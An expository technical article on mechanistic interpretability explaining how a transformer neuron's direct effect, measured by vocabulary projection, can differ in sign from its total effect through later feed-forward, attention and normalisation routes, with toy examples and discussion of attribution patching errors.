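# Tracing a neuron's indirect effect through later feed-forward layers, and when its vocabulary projection misleads

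## Neurons, feed-forward blocks and the routes to the output

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers to compute a score for every token that could come next. Much of each layer consists of neurons, each of which detects a pattern in the model's running state and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to that state. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations, often want to know how one neuron affects the output. A quick way to find out is to multiply the neuron's vector by the model's output matrix, which shows which tokens' scores the vector directly raises or lowers. This calculation leaves out the later layers, which all take the vector as part of their input and may change their own output as a result. The neuron's indirect effect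 is the effect of those changes on the final scores, and it can be larger than the direct effect and opposite to it.

### The residual stream

At each token position the model carries one vector, the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and every layer adds to it. This description of the transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

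A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: for each position it computes a weight on that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of vectors computed from them. The feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP or FFN, processes each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, leave out the normalisation steps and write layer $\ell$ as

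$$x_\ell^{\text{mid}} = x_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(x_\ell^{\text{mid}}).$$

Both kinds of block add their output to the state without overwriting it, so the final state is the sum of the embedding and all the block outputs, and an analyst can split it into those parts exactly. The parts still depend on one another because each block computes its output from the sum of everything before it, so changing one early term changes many later ones.

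### A feed-forward block as a sum over neurons

The same splitting works inside a feed-forward block. A neuron is one hidden unit of the block, with an activation $a_i$ (a single number that depends on the input) and a write vector $w_i$ (a column of output weights that stays the same for every input). The block's output is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i.$$

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses this sum for protein language models, and *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) uses it to pick out single neurons in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The product $a_i w_i$ is the neuron's contribution.

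In the older design, the activation is $a_i = \phi(r_i \cdot x)$, where the single read vector $r_i$ is a row of input weights. The function $\phi$ might be ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron can therefore add its write vector or add nothing, but it can't subtract the vector.

Most recent open models use a gated block instead. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe its neurons as having two "readers" and one "writer". With a gate read vector $g_i$ and a linear read vector $r_i$, the activation is

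$$a_i(x) = \phi(g_i \cdot x)\,(r_i \cdot x).$$

The most common version, SwiGLU, uses the Swish function, $\phi(s) = s \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(s)$. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use SwiGLU. Gemma uses a similar design, GeGLU.

The linear factor can take either sign, so the activation can too. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the same neuron can therefore add its write vector to the residual stream or subtract it, depending on the context. Suppose the gate reading is 2 and the linear reading is −3. Swish turns the 2 into about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × −3, or about −5.3. If adding one unit of the write vector would raise a token's score by 0.1, the neuron lowers that score by about 0.53.

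Negative activations are common. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, over text in seven languages, the full product was positive about 50% of the time and the gate factor alone about 25%. The small negative values that Swish gives for negative inputs also matter more than their size suggests. In a test that steered a model out of English, edits to English-selective neurons with a negative average gate value produced the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for neurons with a positive average.

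Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of the activation. Both features use the same write vector, but with opposite signs. At high activations, each feature responds to roughly one input direction, which is the sum of the two read vectors for the positive feature and their difference for the negative one.

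Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $r_i$ and $w_i$ doesn't change what a gated neuron computes, so the sign of the write vector $w_i$ is meaningless by itself. Any statement about which way the neuron pushes has to use $a_i w_i$ on a particular input.

### From the final state to a logit difference

After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$. The results are the logits, the scores that the softmax function then turns into probabilities. Many models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides the state $x$ by its root-mean-square size $\sigma$ and rescales each coordinate by a learned gain; call the diagonal matrix of gains $G$. The logit difference between a target token $t$ and a rival token $r$ is then

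$$D = \frac{q \cdot x}{\sigma}, \qquad q = G\,(u_t - u_r).$$

The vector $q$ is the readout direction. While $\sigma$ stays fixed, moving the final state along $q$ raises the target's logit relative to the rival's. The logit difference is convenient because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and is unaffected by anything that shifts all the logits equally.

Whether a contribution favours the target depends on its alignment with $q$. Alignment can be measured by the dot product, which reflects the sizes of the two vectors, or by the cosine, which ignores them. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) stresses that the size of a change in the internal state does not determine the sign of this alignment, and that a positive value favours the correct answer only relative to the chosen competitor. Huang and Liu found a case where the sign of a neuron's effect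 on an answer depended on the competitor. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and raised the activation of one neuron in layer 29. The edit clearly favoured 17 over 23 in 17 of 18 prompts, but it lowered 17 relative to 15 in all 18.

Vocabulary projection multiplies an internal vector, here the write vector $w_i$, by the unembedding matrix to get one number per token. Avrahamy and colleagues take the tokens with the highest numbers to be those the neuron most strongly promotes, and the tokens with the lowest numbers to be those it most strongly suppresses. When the activation is negative, the two lists swap. Subtracting the rival's number from the target's gives the alignment of $w_i$ with $u_t - u_r$, which is the readout direction without the gain.

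### Total, direct and indirect effects

To find a neuron's causal effect, an experimenter changes its activation and compares runs of the model on the same prompt. The change is often an ablation, which replaces the activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. The runs differ in what the experimenter allows to change.

| Run | The neuron's activation | Later blocks and the final scale $\sigma$ |
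|---|---|---|
| Original | Original value | Original values |
| For the total effect | Altered value | The model recomputes them |
| For the direct effect | Altered value | The experimenter holds them at their original values |

The total effect is the logit difference in the second run minus that in the original run. The direct effect is the logit difference in the third run minus that in the original run. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. All three measure the effect of the alteration, so a negative total effect under ablation means that removing the neuron lowers the logit difference and its presence raises it.

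*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of how language models respond to ablation, defines the total and direct effects in the same way. It shows that, with $\sigma$ fixed, the direct effect of changing a layer's output is the unembedding of that change. For a single neuron whose activation goes from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, the direct effect is $(a_i' - a_i)(q \cdot w_i)/\sigma$. Vocabulary projection, with the right activation and gain, therefore measures only the direct effect.

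Their indirect effect requires a separate run that restores the neuron's original value and sets the later components to their values from the ablation. For a logit difference with $\sigma$ fixed, the result matches the subtraction above, because the output is then linear in what each component adds. If $\sigma$ can change, the two results can differ.

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the influence of a cause among the intermediate variables, called mediators, that carry it. Here a mediator is any later component through which part of a neuron's effect passes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces direct and indirect effects to Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001, and credits Vig and colleagues with bringing the method to neurons and attention heads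 in 2020.

The older usage of "indirect effect" can confuse readers who move between papers. Mueller and colleagues treat the model's input as the cause and the neuron as the mediator, so they call the whole change that follows an intervention on the neuron an indirect effect. The same change is a total effect if the altered neuron is treated as the cause. Mueller and colleagues also subtract the altered run from the original one, which reverses the sign.

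### Four routes to the output

A change in a neuron can reach the logit difference in four ways.

- Straight to the readout: the residual stream carries the changed contribution to the last layer, and the unembedding converts it into logits.
- Through later feed-forward blocks: the change alters their input, their neurons take different activations, and their outputs change.
- Through later attention: the change alters which positions a later attention block weights, or the vectors that it copies from them.
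- Through the final normalisation: the change alters the size of the final state, and so the number that divides every logit.

For a neuron in layer $k$ at the position where the model makes its prediction, these routes add up exactly. Write $\Delta$ for an induced change, the difference in a later state or block output between the run with the alteration and the run without it, and $D'$ and $\sigma'$ for the values in the altered run. Then

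$$\Delta D = \frac{q \cdot w_i\,\Delta a_i}{\sigma} + \sum_{\ell > k} \frac{q \cdot \Delta\mathrm{FFN}_\ell}{\sigma} + \sum_{\ell > k} \frac{q \cdot \Delta\mathrm{Attn}_\ell}{\sigma} + D'\left(1 - \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the direct effect and the other three make up the indirect effect. The last term is proportional to the logit difference. If the alteration makes the final state 1% larger, this route shrinks the difference by about 1%, whichever token leads. The sum assigns each change to the last component that adds it to the stream, so an influence that goes through attention and then a feed-forward block counts under feed-forward.

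When the neuron sits at an earlier position than the prediction, the first term is zero. Only attention carries information across positions, so the entire effect is indirect. For example, Huang and Liu raised their layer-29 neuron's activation only at the position just before the answer, and the model's reply changed from 17 to 15. Both runs produced the digit 1 first, and the edit had ended before the model processed that digit, so it could affect the second digit only through what later attention retrieved from the edited position.

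The same experiment shows that later feed-forward blocks can make total effects differ even when direct contributions are nearly equal. Huang and Liu replaced either the output of one attention head or the outputs of the other heads in its layer, and the two replacements made similar immediate contributions to the readout. Their final effects on the choice between 7 and 5 nevertheless differed by 0.119 nat, a change of about 13% in the odds. When Huang and Liu held the last two feed-forward outputs fixed, the gap fell to 0.0025 nat. Those blocks therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference, although the effect was small and was measured on one selected prompt.

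Different routes can also have opposing effects. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) splits the effect of an internal edit according to whether it passed through selected late attention and feed-forward layers. In Qwen2.5, paths through attention alone contributed +4.2 thousandths and paths through feed-forward layers alone contributed −2.5 thousandths. In Llama3.2, attention-only paths contributed −12.7 thousandths, partly offset by +6.0 thousandths from paths through both kinds of layer. Paths that avoided the selected layers could still pass through unselected ones, so they do not isolate a direct effect.

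A neuron can lower a logit difference through its direct route yet raise it when all its routes are included. Its vocabulary projection covers only the direct route, so the projection can give the wrong sign for the neuron's total effect.

### Its own block or a later one

Saying that a neuron "opposes the feed-forward block" can mean that its contribution points against the output of its own block. That output includes the neuron's contribution, so opposition means only that the other neurons together push harder the other way. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) explains that all neurons in a block compute their activations from the same input, so zeroing one leaves the others unchanged. The block loses exactly $a_i w_i$. (Some models normalise the block's output before adding it to the stream, and in those models the removal also rescales the rest.) A neuron's own block at the same position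 therefore never mediates its effect.

A later feed-forward block can carry part of a neuron's effect to the output, since the neuron's contribution forms part of the block's input. The sum over routes includes only the change that intervening on the neuron causes in the later block's output, and this change can point in the opposite direction from the block's output in the original run. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward blocks in a 7-billion-parameter model often lowered the score of the model's top token on factual prompts. When the researchers ablated an earlier attention layer that promoted the token, the late blocks lowered its score less. The change caused by the ablation therefore raised the token's score, even though the blocks' original output lowered it.

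## How an opposed neuron can end up pushing the same way

A toy model with three coordinates shows how a later unit can reverse the sign of a neuron's effect. The model has no attention or normalisation, so the logit difference is the dot product of the final state and the readout direction.

### A three-coordinate example

Let the readout direction be $q = (1,0,0)$, which makes the logit difference equal to the first coordinate of the final state. On a certain input the neuron adds $(-0.5, 1, 0)$ to an empty residual stream, and the rest of its block adds $(2,0,0)$. Along the readout, then, the neuron subtracts 0.5 where the other neurons add 2. One later unit reads the second coordinate, $x_2$, and adds

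$$\max(0, x_2)\,(1.5, 0, 0).$$

To find the effect of the neuron's presence, take the run without the neuron as the original run and switch the neuron on.

| Run | State after the neuron's block | Later unit adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron off | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2.0 |
| Neuron on, later unit fixed at its original output | (1.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Neuron on, later unit recomputed | (1.5, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0, 0) | 3.0 |

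The direct effect is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 and the total effect is 3.0 − 2.0 = +1.0, so the indirect effect is +1.5. Starting from the last row and ablating the neuron would flip all three signs.

The rest of the block writes nothing into the second coordinate, so the later unit doesn't respond to it, and the total effect of the rest of the block equals its direct effect, +2. The neuron and the rest of the block therefore both raise the logit difference, although their direct effects oppose each other. In a real model, the later layers would respond to the rest of the block too, so showing that a neuron ends up pushing the same way as the rest of its block requires comparing their total effects.

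Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues note in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) that such a reversal is possible in theory. They also compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, as it answered multiple-choice questions. For the 45 attention heads and feed-forward blocks with the largest positive direct effects, the total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for the gap.

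### The part of the write vector that the readout misses

The neuron's second coordinate determines the sign of its total effect but contributes nothing to its direct effect, because $q \cdot (0,1,0) = 0$. If the neuron wrote $(-0.5, -1, 0)$ instead, its direct effect would still be −0.5, but the later unit would not activate, so the total effect would also be −0.5. Two neurons with identical direct effects on a logit difference can therefore have total effects of opposite sign.

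Any write vector splits into a part along the readout direction and a part perpendicular to it. Only the first part directly affects the chosen pair of tokens, but a later neuron's read vector can overlap with either part. The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the perpendicular part can lie anywhere in a 767-dimensional space. This part may also change the scores of other tokens. A vocabulary projection of the whole write vector could then show a strong push on unrelated words without showing that the vector matters for the chosen pair.

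One of the Chinchilla heads had a total effect far larger than its direct effect. It moves information about the correct answer to the final position, where later heads use that information to find the matching letter. *CLIP*, a model that matches images with text, has a similar pattern in its feed-forward layers. According to *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), earlier work had found that the direct contributions of these layers were close to constant. The paper therefore follows each neuron's contribution through the later attention layers. ("Second-order" there means a route with one intermediate step, which is different from the second-order term of a Taylor expansion.)

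### A threshold makes the sign depend on context

If the later unit instead has a threshold of 1, it adds $\max(0, x_2 - 1)\,(1.5,0,0)$. The neuron raises $x_2$ from 0 to 1, which reaches the threshold but does not exceed it, so the later unit adds nothing and the total effect returns to −0.5.

Suppose that some other component has already written an amount $s$ into the second coordinate. The neuron then raises $x_2$ from $s$ to $s + 1$, and its total effect is

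$$-0.5 + 1.5\,\big[\max(0, s) - \max(0, s-1)\big].$$

The total effect is −0.5 at $s = 0$. At $s = 1/3$ the direct and indirect effects cancel and the total is zero, and from $s = 1$ upwards it is +1.0. The neuron's activation, weights and direct effect are the same throughout. The sign of its total effect therefore depends on the input as well as the neuron, and averaging over inputs can hide that the effect is positive on some and negative on others.

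### The effect through one later neuron

The same calculation works for any later neuron if the change is small. Let neuron $i$ add $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, and let neuron $j$ in a later block have read vector $r_j$, input $s_j = r_j \cdot x$, activation $\phi(s_j)$ and write vector $w_j$. The effect then builds up in three steps.

1. Neuron $i$'s contribution changes neuron $j$'s input by $a_i\,(r_j \cdot w_i)$.
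2. For a small change, neuron $j$'s activation changes by that amount times the slope $\phi'(s_j)$.
3. Neuron $j$ writes the change along $w_j$, which moves the logit difference by $q \cdot w_j$ per unit of activation.

Multiplying these gives the first-order effect through neuron $j$:

$$I_j \approx a_i\,(r_j \cdot w_i)\;\phi'(s_j)\;(q \cdot w_j).$$

In the original example, the activation, the overlap and the slope are all 1 (taking the slope with the neuron on), and the later unit's push on the readout is 1.5. Their product is +1.5, which is exact because the later unit's response is a straight line between $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. Real models also normalise each block's input and the final state. As long as both scales stay fixed, this only divides the product by positive numbers.

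The overlap $r_j \cdot w_i$ depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it without running the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats two components in GPT-2 small as connected when the directions one writes align with the directions the other reads far more closely than chance would predict. Two random directions in the model's 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

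Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested how much this overlap predicts. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two "core" neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then measured the coupling, or how strongly the core's signal reached the answer, through each of 81 later directions, which included neurons and parts of attention heads. Coupling tended to be stronger when the core's write vector aligned better with the later direction's read weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the models. Alignment predicted the size of the coupling but not its sign. One reason is that, in the formula, the sign also depends on the later neuron's slope and on which way its own write vector pushes the readout.

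### Exciting a promoter and inhibiting a suppressor

A later neuron is a promoter if its write vector raises the logit difference ($q \cdot w_j > 0$) and a suppressor if its write vector lowers it. An earlier contribution excites the later neuron if it raises that neuron's input and inhibits the neuron if it lowers that input. When the slope is positive, there are four cases.

| | Later neuron is a promoter | Later neuron is a suppressor |
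|---|---|---|
| Contribution excites it | Raises the logit difference | Lowers it |
| Contribution inhibits it | Lowers the logit difference | Raises it |

In the three-coordinate example, the neuron excites a promoter. It can get the same result by inhibiting a suppressor if the later unit instead adds $\max(0, 1 - x_2)\,(-1.5,0,0)$. Without the neuron, this unit is active and lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0.5. With the neuron on, $x_2$ rises to 1, so the unit outputs zero and the logit difference is 1.5. The direct, indirect and total effects are again −0.5, +1.5 and +1.0.

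A ReLU suppressor has to be active before anything can inhibit it, but a promoter can start out inactive. Finding routes through inhibited suppressors therefore means checking which later neurons are active in the run without the original neuron. The distinction is slightly less sharp for Swish and GELU, the smooth activation functions in most recent models, because they still respond slightly to negative inputs. Swish slopes downwards for inputs below about −1.28, so all four entries in the table swap signs there.

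Language models contain neurons that suppress the correct answer. *ADAG* (2026), a method for grouping neurons that play similar parts in a computation, found a group of them in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a prompt whose answer was Austin. Setting the group's activations to zero raised the probability of Austin from 96.5% to 98.4%, which more than doubled the odds, from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1. Any earlier neuron that inhibited this group would help Austin by that route, whatever its own direct effect. The experiment shows that the group suppresses Austin, but it doesn't show which earlier neurons control the group.

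### Gated later neurons

In a gated neuron, an earlier contribution can change either the gate factor or the linear factor, so the slope and overlap in the formula give way to a sum of two terms:

$$I_j \approx a_i\,\Big[\phi'(g_j \cdot x)\,(r_j \cdot x)\,(g_j \cdot w_i) \;+\; \phi(g_j \cdot x)\,(r_j \cdot w_i)\Big]\,(q \cdot w_j).$$

The first term is the route through the gate, and the second is the route through the linear factor. Suppose the gate reading is again 2 and the linear reading is −3, and an earlier neuron raises both by 0.1. Swish is about 1.76 at 2, with a slope of about 1.09, so the gate route changes the activation by 1.09 × 0.1 × −3, or about −0.33. The linear route changes it by 1.76 × 0.1, or about +0.18. In total, the activation falls by about 0.15. If the linear reading were +3, the same contribution would raise the activation by about 0.50. So the sign of the effect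 can change with the later neuron's current input, even without a threshold.

The sign of a gated neuron's write vector does not by itself show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the target, so the labels "promoter" and "suppressor" have to refer to its actual contribution $a_j w_j$. The earlier neuron either strengthens a contribution that already favours the target or weakens one that opposes it.

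### Routes with several steps

A contribution can also pass through several later blocks in turn. For each later block $\ell$, let $J_\ell$ be its Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in the block's input into the resulting change in its output. The residual stream carries the original change forward and adds the block's response, so each block multiplies the change by $I + J_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $n$ later blocks, the first-order total effect is

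$$a_i\; q^\top (I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\, w_i.$$

For two later blocks, the product expands to

$$a_i\,\big[\,q^\top w_i + q^\top J_1 w_i + q^\top J_2 w_i + q^\top J_2 J_1 w_i\,\big].$$

The first term is the direct effect. The next two go through one block each, and the last goes through both. A feed-forward block's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, $J_\ell = \sum_j \phi'(s_j)\, w_j r_j^\top$ in the ungated case, and substituting it into a one-block term gives the formula for $I_j$. Each extra neuron on a route multiplies the effect by one more overlap and one more slope. If $a_i$ and all the slopes are positive, the route raises the logit difference when the number of negative overlaps is even, counting the last neuron's overlap with the readout.

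Each later block doubles the number of terms. With 20 later blocks there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, and all but one of them are indirect. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into readable programs with a variable for each path. The full program grows exponentially with depth, so they had to prune it to make it usable. Counting paths through individual neurons gives far larger numbers. A plain 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer and 784 inputs has about $10^{28}$ paths, according to Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*.

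Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, sums over all the routes in a single backward pass, so researchers don't have to list them. They do have to decide which routes to include. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) stops the gradient at the feed-forward layers between two neurons to isolate the link between them. Without this step, the gradient gives the first neuron's total effect on the second, including routes through other neurons.

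*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranks neurons in Pythia models by their influence on the output, using a method that underweights neurons that act through later feed-forward blocks. The paper notes that if those routes are included, an earlier neuron and the later neuron that carries its effect can both get credit for the same effect. For an opposed neuron, including the routes can change the sign of the result. In the three-coordinate example, a gradient that leaves out the later unit gives −0.5 and the full gradient gives +1.0.

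### The condition for reversal

The total effect has the opposite sign to the direct effect when the indirect effects, summed over all routes, oppose the direct effect and are larger in magnitude. The ratio of indirect to direct effect is then below −1. This ratio is −3 in the original example and 0 when the threshold silences the later unit. When it is between −1 and 0, the later layers weaken the direct effect without reversing it.

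To first order, the activation $a_i$ scales the direct and indirect effects equally, so its size and sign don't affect their ratio. Whether the indirect effect reverses the direct one depends only on the write vector and the current state of the later layers. A reversal happens more easily when $q \cdot w_i$ is close to zero, because a small indirect effect is then enough. Reversing a direct effect of −0.01 is therefore less surprising than reversing one of −0.5, and usually less important.

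The published evidence shows strong opposition more clearly than it shows reversal. Of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 were counterweights, which push the answer against the core's signal, and 16 were relays, which push it the same way. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the gap between the right and wrong answers in the normal run, and its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then inverted the core's signal. But the core neurons' total effects still supported the right answer, so the counterweights had weakened those effects without reversing them. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other neurons, because the researchers chose directions whose vocabulary projections contained words for truth or falsity.

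Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two neurons closer to the point where the indirect effect cancels the direct effect. On a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, these neurons in Pythia-12B had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The indirect effect must therefore have offset either 81% or 119% of the direct effect for the first neuron, and either 92% or 108% for the second. The ratios compare absolute sizes, so they don't show whether either total effect changed sign. Both neurons were unusual, since the researchers picked them as cases that gradients had badly underestimated. Among all neurons with a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77, so the total effect was usually larger.

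A neuron's effects can cancel across many paths at once. Liu and colleagues found a neuron in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. The neuron was connected to that score by 16,384 paths, many of them strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. The researchers conclude that excitation and inhibition are properties of paths, not neurons.

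The closest reported case of a full reversal comes from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). It examines how induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, affect neurons that adjust how confident the output is. Some of these neurons become more active when a sequence repeats. The induction heads' direct effect on them is often negative, yet turning the heads off makes the neurons less active, so the heads' overall effect is positive. The paper infers that intermediate components convert the negative signal into a positive one. This case only partly matches that of an opposed neuron, because the effect starts at attention heads and ends at a neuron's activation instead of a logit difference.

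### Where the first-order formula fails

The formula assumes that each slope stays the same while the contribution changes, but a threshold makes the slope change. The later unit from before has a threshold of 1. If the neuron's activation is 2, it adds $(-1, 2, 0)$, and its true total effect is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. In the run with the neuron off, the later unit's slope is zero, so the formula predicts −1, which has the wrong sign. In the run with the neuron on, the slope is 1, so the formula predicts +2, which is four times the true effect.

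Researchers call this approximation attribution patching. They multiply a component's change by the gradient instead of rerunning the model for every component. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which it misses important components. The first is a flat region like the one in the example, where the starting slope is close to zero although the full change leaves the region. The second is near-cancellation between the direct and indirect effects, which happens when an opposed neuron is close to the reversal point. Suppose the direct effect is −0.50 and the indirect effect is +0.55, for a total of +0.05. If the gradient underestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes −0.005, which is a tenth of the true size and has the wrong sign.

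In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of attribution patching's error to the response of the later network. Across three model families, the whole network's response had 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. Over 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

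Their correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. For a neuron switched on from zero, that gives

$$\Delta D \approx a_i\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_i} + \frac{1}{2}\,a_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial a_i^2}.$$

Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a warning score. When the score approaches 1, curvature may change the sign of the estimate. Near-cancellation makes the first term small, which tends to raise the score. The correction cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on one task in Gemma-2-2B, but raised it from 22% to 47% on a task in Pythia-410M, where the changes were too large for the expansion. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the Pythia-410M error to 18%.

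The threshold example shows why smaller steps help. A single second-order correction adds nothing because the later unit has zero slope and zero curvature at the starting point. Five equal steps from an activation of 0 to 2 sample the slope at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and the last two points lie above the threshold. The estimated total is +0.2, which is still short of +0.5 but has the right sign.

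Estimating each neuron's effect separately misses the interactions that arise when several are altered together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence, removed feed-forward blocks one at a time and found that none after the first mattered much. But removing all the later blocks together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name.

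Changes within a neuron's normal range may be safer. When Zhang and Wang altered neurons after their activation function, the second-order correction made little difference (2–7%), which they attribute to a nearly linear response. Ahmad and colleagues likewise found that a later direction's contribution changed almost linearly as they moved the core's activation between its values on a true statement and on the matching false one. Lines fitted to three settings predicted two others with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, but the response leveled off under larger changes. However, each of their points is an average over 478 to 598 pairs of statements. If different prompts cross a threshold at different settings, the average can look smooth even though the response on each prompt changes slope abruptly.

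## Reading a neuron's direct output in vocabulary space

If the final scale is held fixed, the direct effect is a linear function of what the neuron writes, so an analyst can compute it from the weights, one activation and the scale, without a first-order approximation. The calculation still involves several choices, and skipping one can change the sign of the result.

### From a write vector to a logit difference

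1. Run the model on the prompt, record the neuron's activation $a_i$, and multiply the write vector by it. The sign of $a_i$ is enough to tell which tokens the neuron favours, but the size of the effect depends on the full value.
2. Multiply each coordinate by the gain of the final normalisation. If the model uses LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, first subtract the vector's average over its coordinates, because LayerNorm does the same to the state.
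3. Centre the token matrix by subtracting the average of all the token vectors from each one.
4. Choose a target token and a rival, and subtract the rival's score from the target's.
5. Divide by the scale $\sigma$ of the final state, and report the resulting dot product together with the cosine.

For a model with RMSNorm, the result is

$$d_i = \frac{a_i}{\sigma}\,(u_t - u_r)\cdot G\,w_i.$$

This is the neuron's direct effect compared with an activation of zero. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses almost the same formula to score every neuron and attention channel in a model, but for a single centred token instead of a pair. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) applies the gain and the LayerNorm correction to the write vector and leaves out the activation.

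A small example shows how much the steps matter. Suppose that a model has two coordinates, the target's vector minus the rival's is (1, −1), and a neuron's write vector is (1, 0.8). The raw projection, which multiplies the write vector by the token matrix and does nothing else, gives 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. If the gains are 0.5 and 1, the result becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If the activation is −2 and the scale is 4, the direct effect is −2 × −0.3 / 4 = +0.15. The raw projection had the right sign only because it left out two things that each reverse it. (Some analysis software folds the gain into the token matrix when it loads a model, in which case applying the gain again would be a mistake.)

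In gated models, the sign of the activation matters for many neurons, and a list of the write vector's top tokens shows only what a neuron promotes when its activation is positive. Oskin found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction in such models had negative activations. Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B that promotes different words depending on the activation's sign. Its activation is positive on technical text about negation and polarity, where it promotes words like "negative" and "positive". It is negative on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817", where the neuron promotes "wasn't", "didn't" and "until".

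Centring the token matrix changes every token's score by the same amount, so it affects neither the ranking of tokens nor any logit difference. It matters when reporting a score for a single token. If a neuron adds 3.0 to the target's logit and 3.2 to the average token's, the target's uncentred score is 3.0, but its centred score is −0.2 because the neuron raises its logit less than the average token's.

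Oh and colleagues also repeated their projections after removing the one, four or eight strongest directions of the token matrix. This narrowed a difference in word frequency between the tokens that two groups of neurons promoted. The filtered lists may help an analyst see what else the neurons have in common, but they no longer give the neurons' effect on the logits, because the model's real output includes the removed directions.

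A natural choice of rival is the token that scores second highest in the original run, because the prediction changes when the gap between it and the top token reaches zero. The analyst has to use the same rival in every run being compared, since the sign of a neuron's effect can depend on that choice.

The dot product measures the size of a contribution's effect on the chosen pair, while the cosine measures how closely the contribution aligns with the readout direction, regardless of its length. In the three-coordinate example, the neuron's contribution (−0.5, 1, 0) has a dot product of −0.5 with the readout direction and a cosine of −0.45. A contribution of (−0.05, 0, 0) has a cosine of −1 but only a tenth of the effect, while (−5, 100, 0) has a cosine of −0.05 and ten times the effect.

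### Comparing the neuron with the rest of its block

To find out whether a neuron opposes its block, the analyst first has to take the neuron out of the block's output:

$$b_{-i} = \mathrm{FFN}(x) - a_i w_i.$$

The analyst then compares $a_i w_i$ with $b_{-i}$. In the three-coordinate example, these are (−0.5, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), with a cosine of −0.45. If the analyst instead compares $a_i w_i$ with the whole output, (1.5, 1, 0), which includes the neuron's own contribution, the cosine is +0.12 and the neuron appears aligned with the block's output.

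The sign changes because the whole output includes the neuron, which always agrees with itself. Writing $n$ for the neuron's contribution and $b$ for the rest,

$$n\cdot(n+b) = |n|^2 + n\cdot b.$$

The term $|n|^2$ outweighs a negative $n \cdot b$ whenever the ratio of the neuron's length to the length of the rest is greater than the absolute value of the cosine between them. Here the ratio is 0.56 and the cosine is −0.45, so the sign flips from negative to positive.

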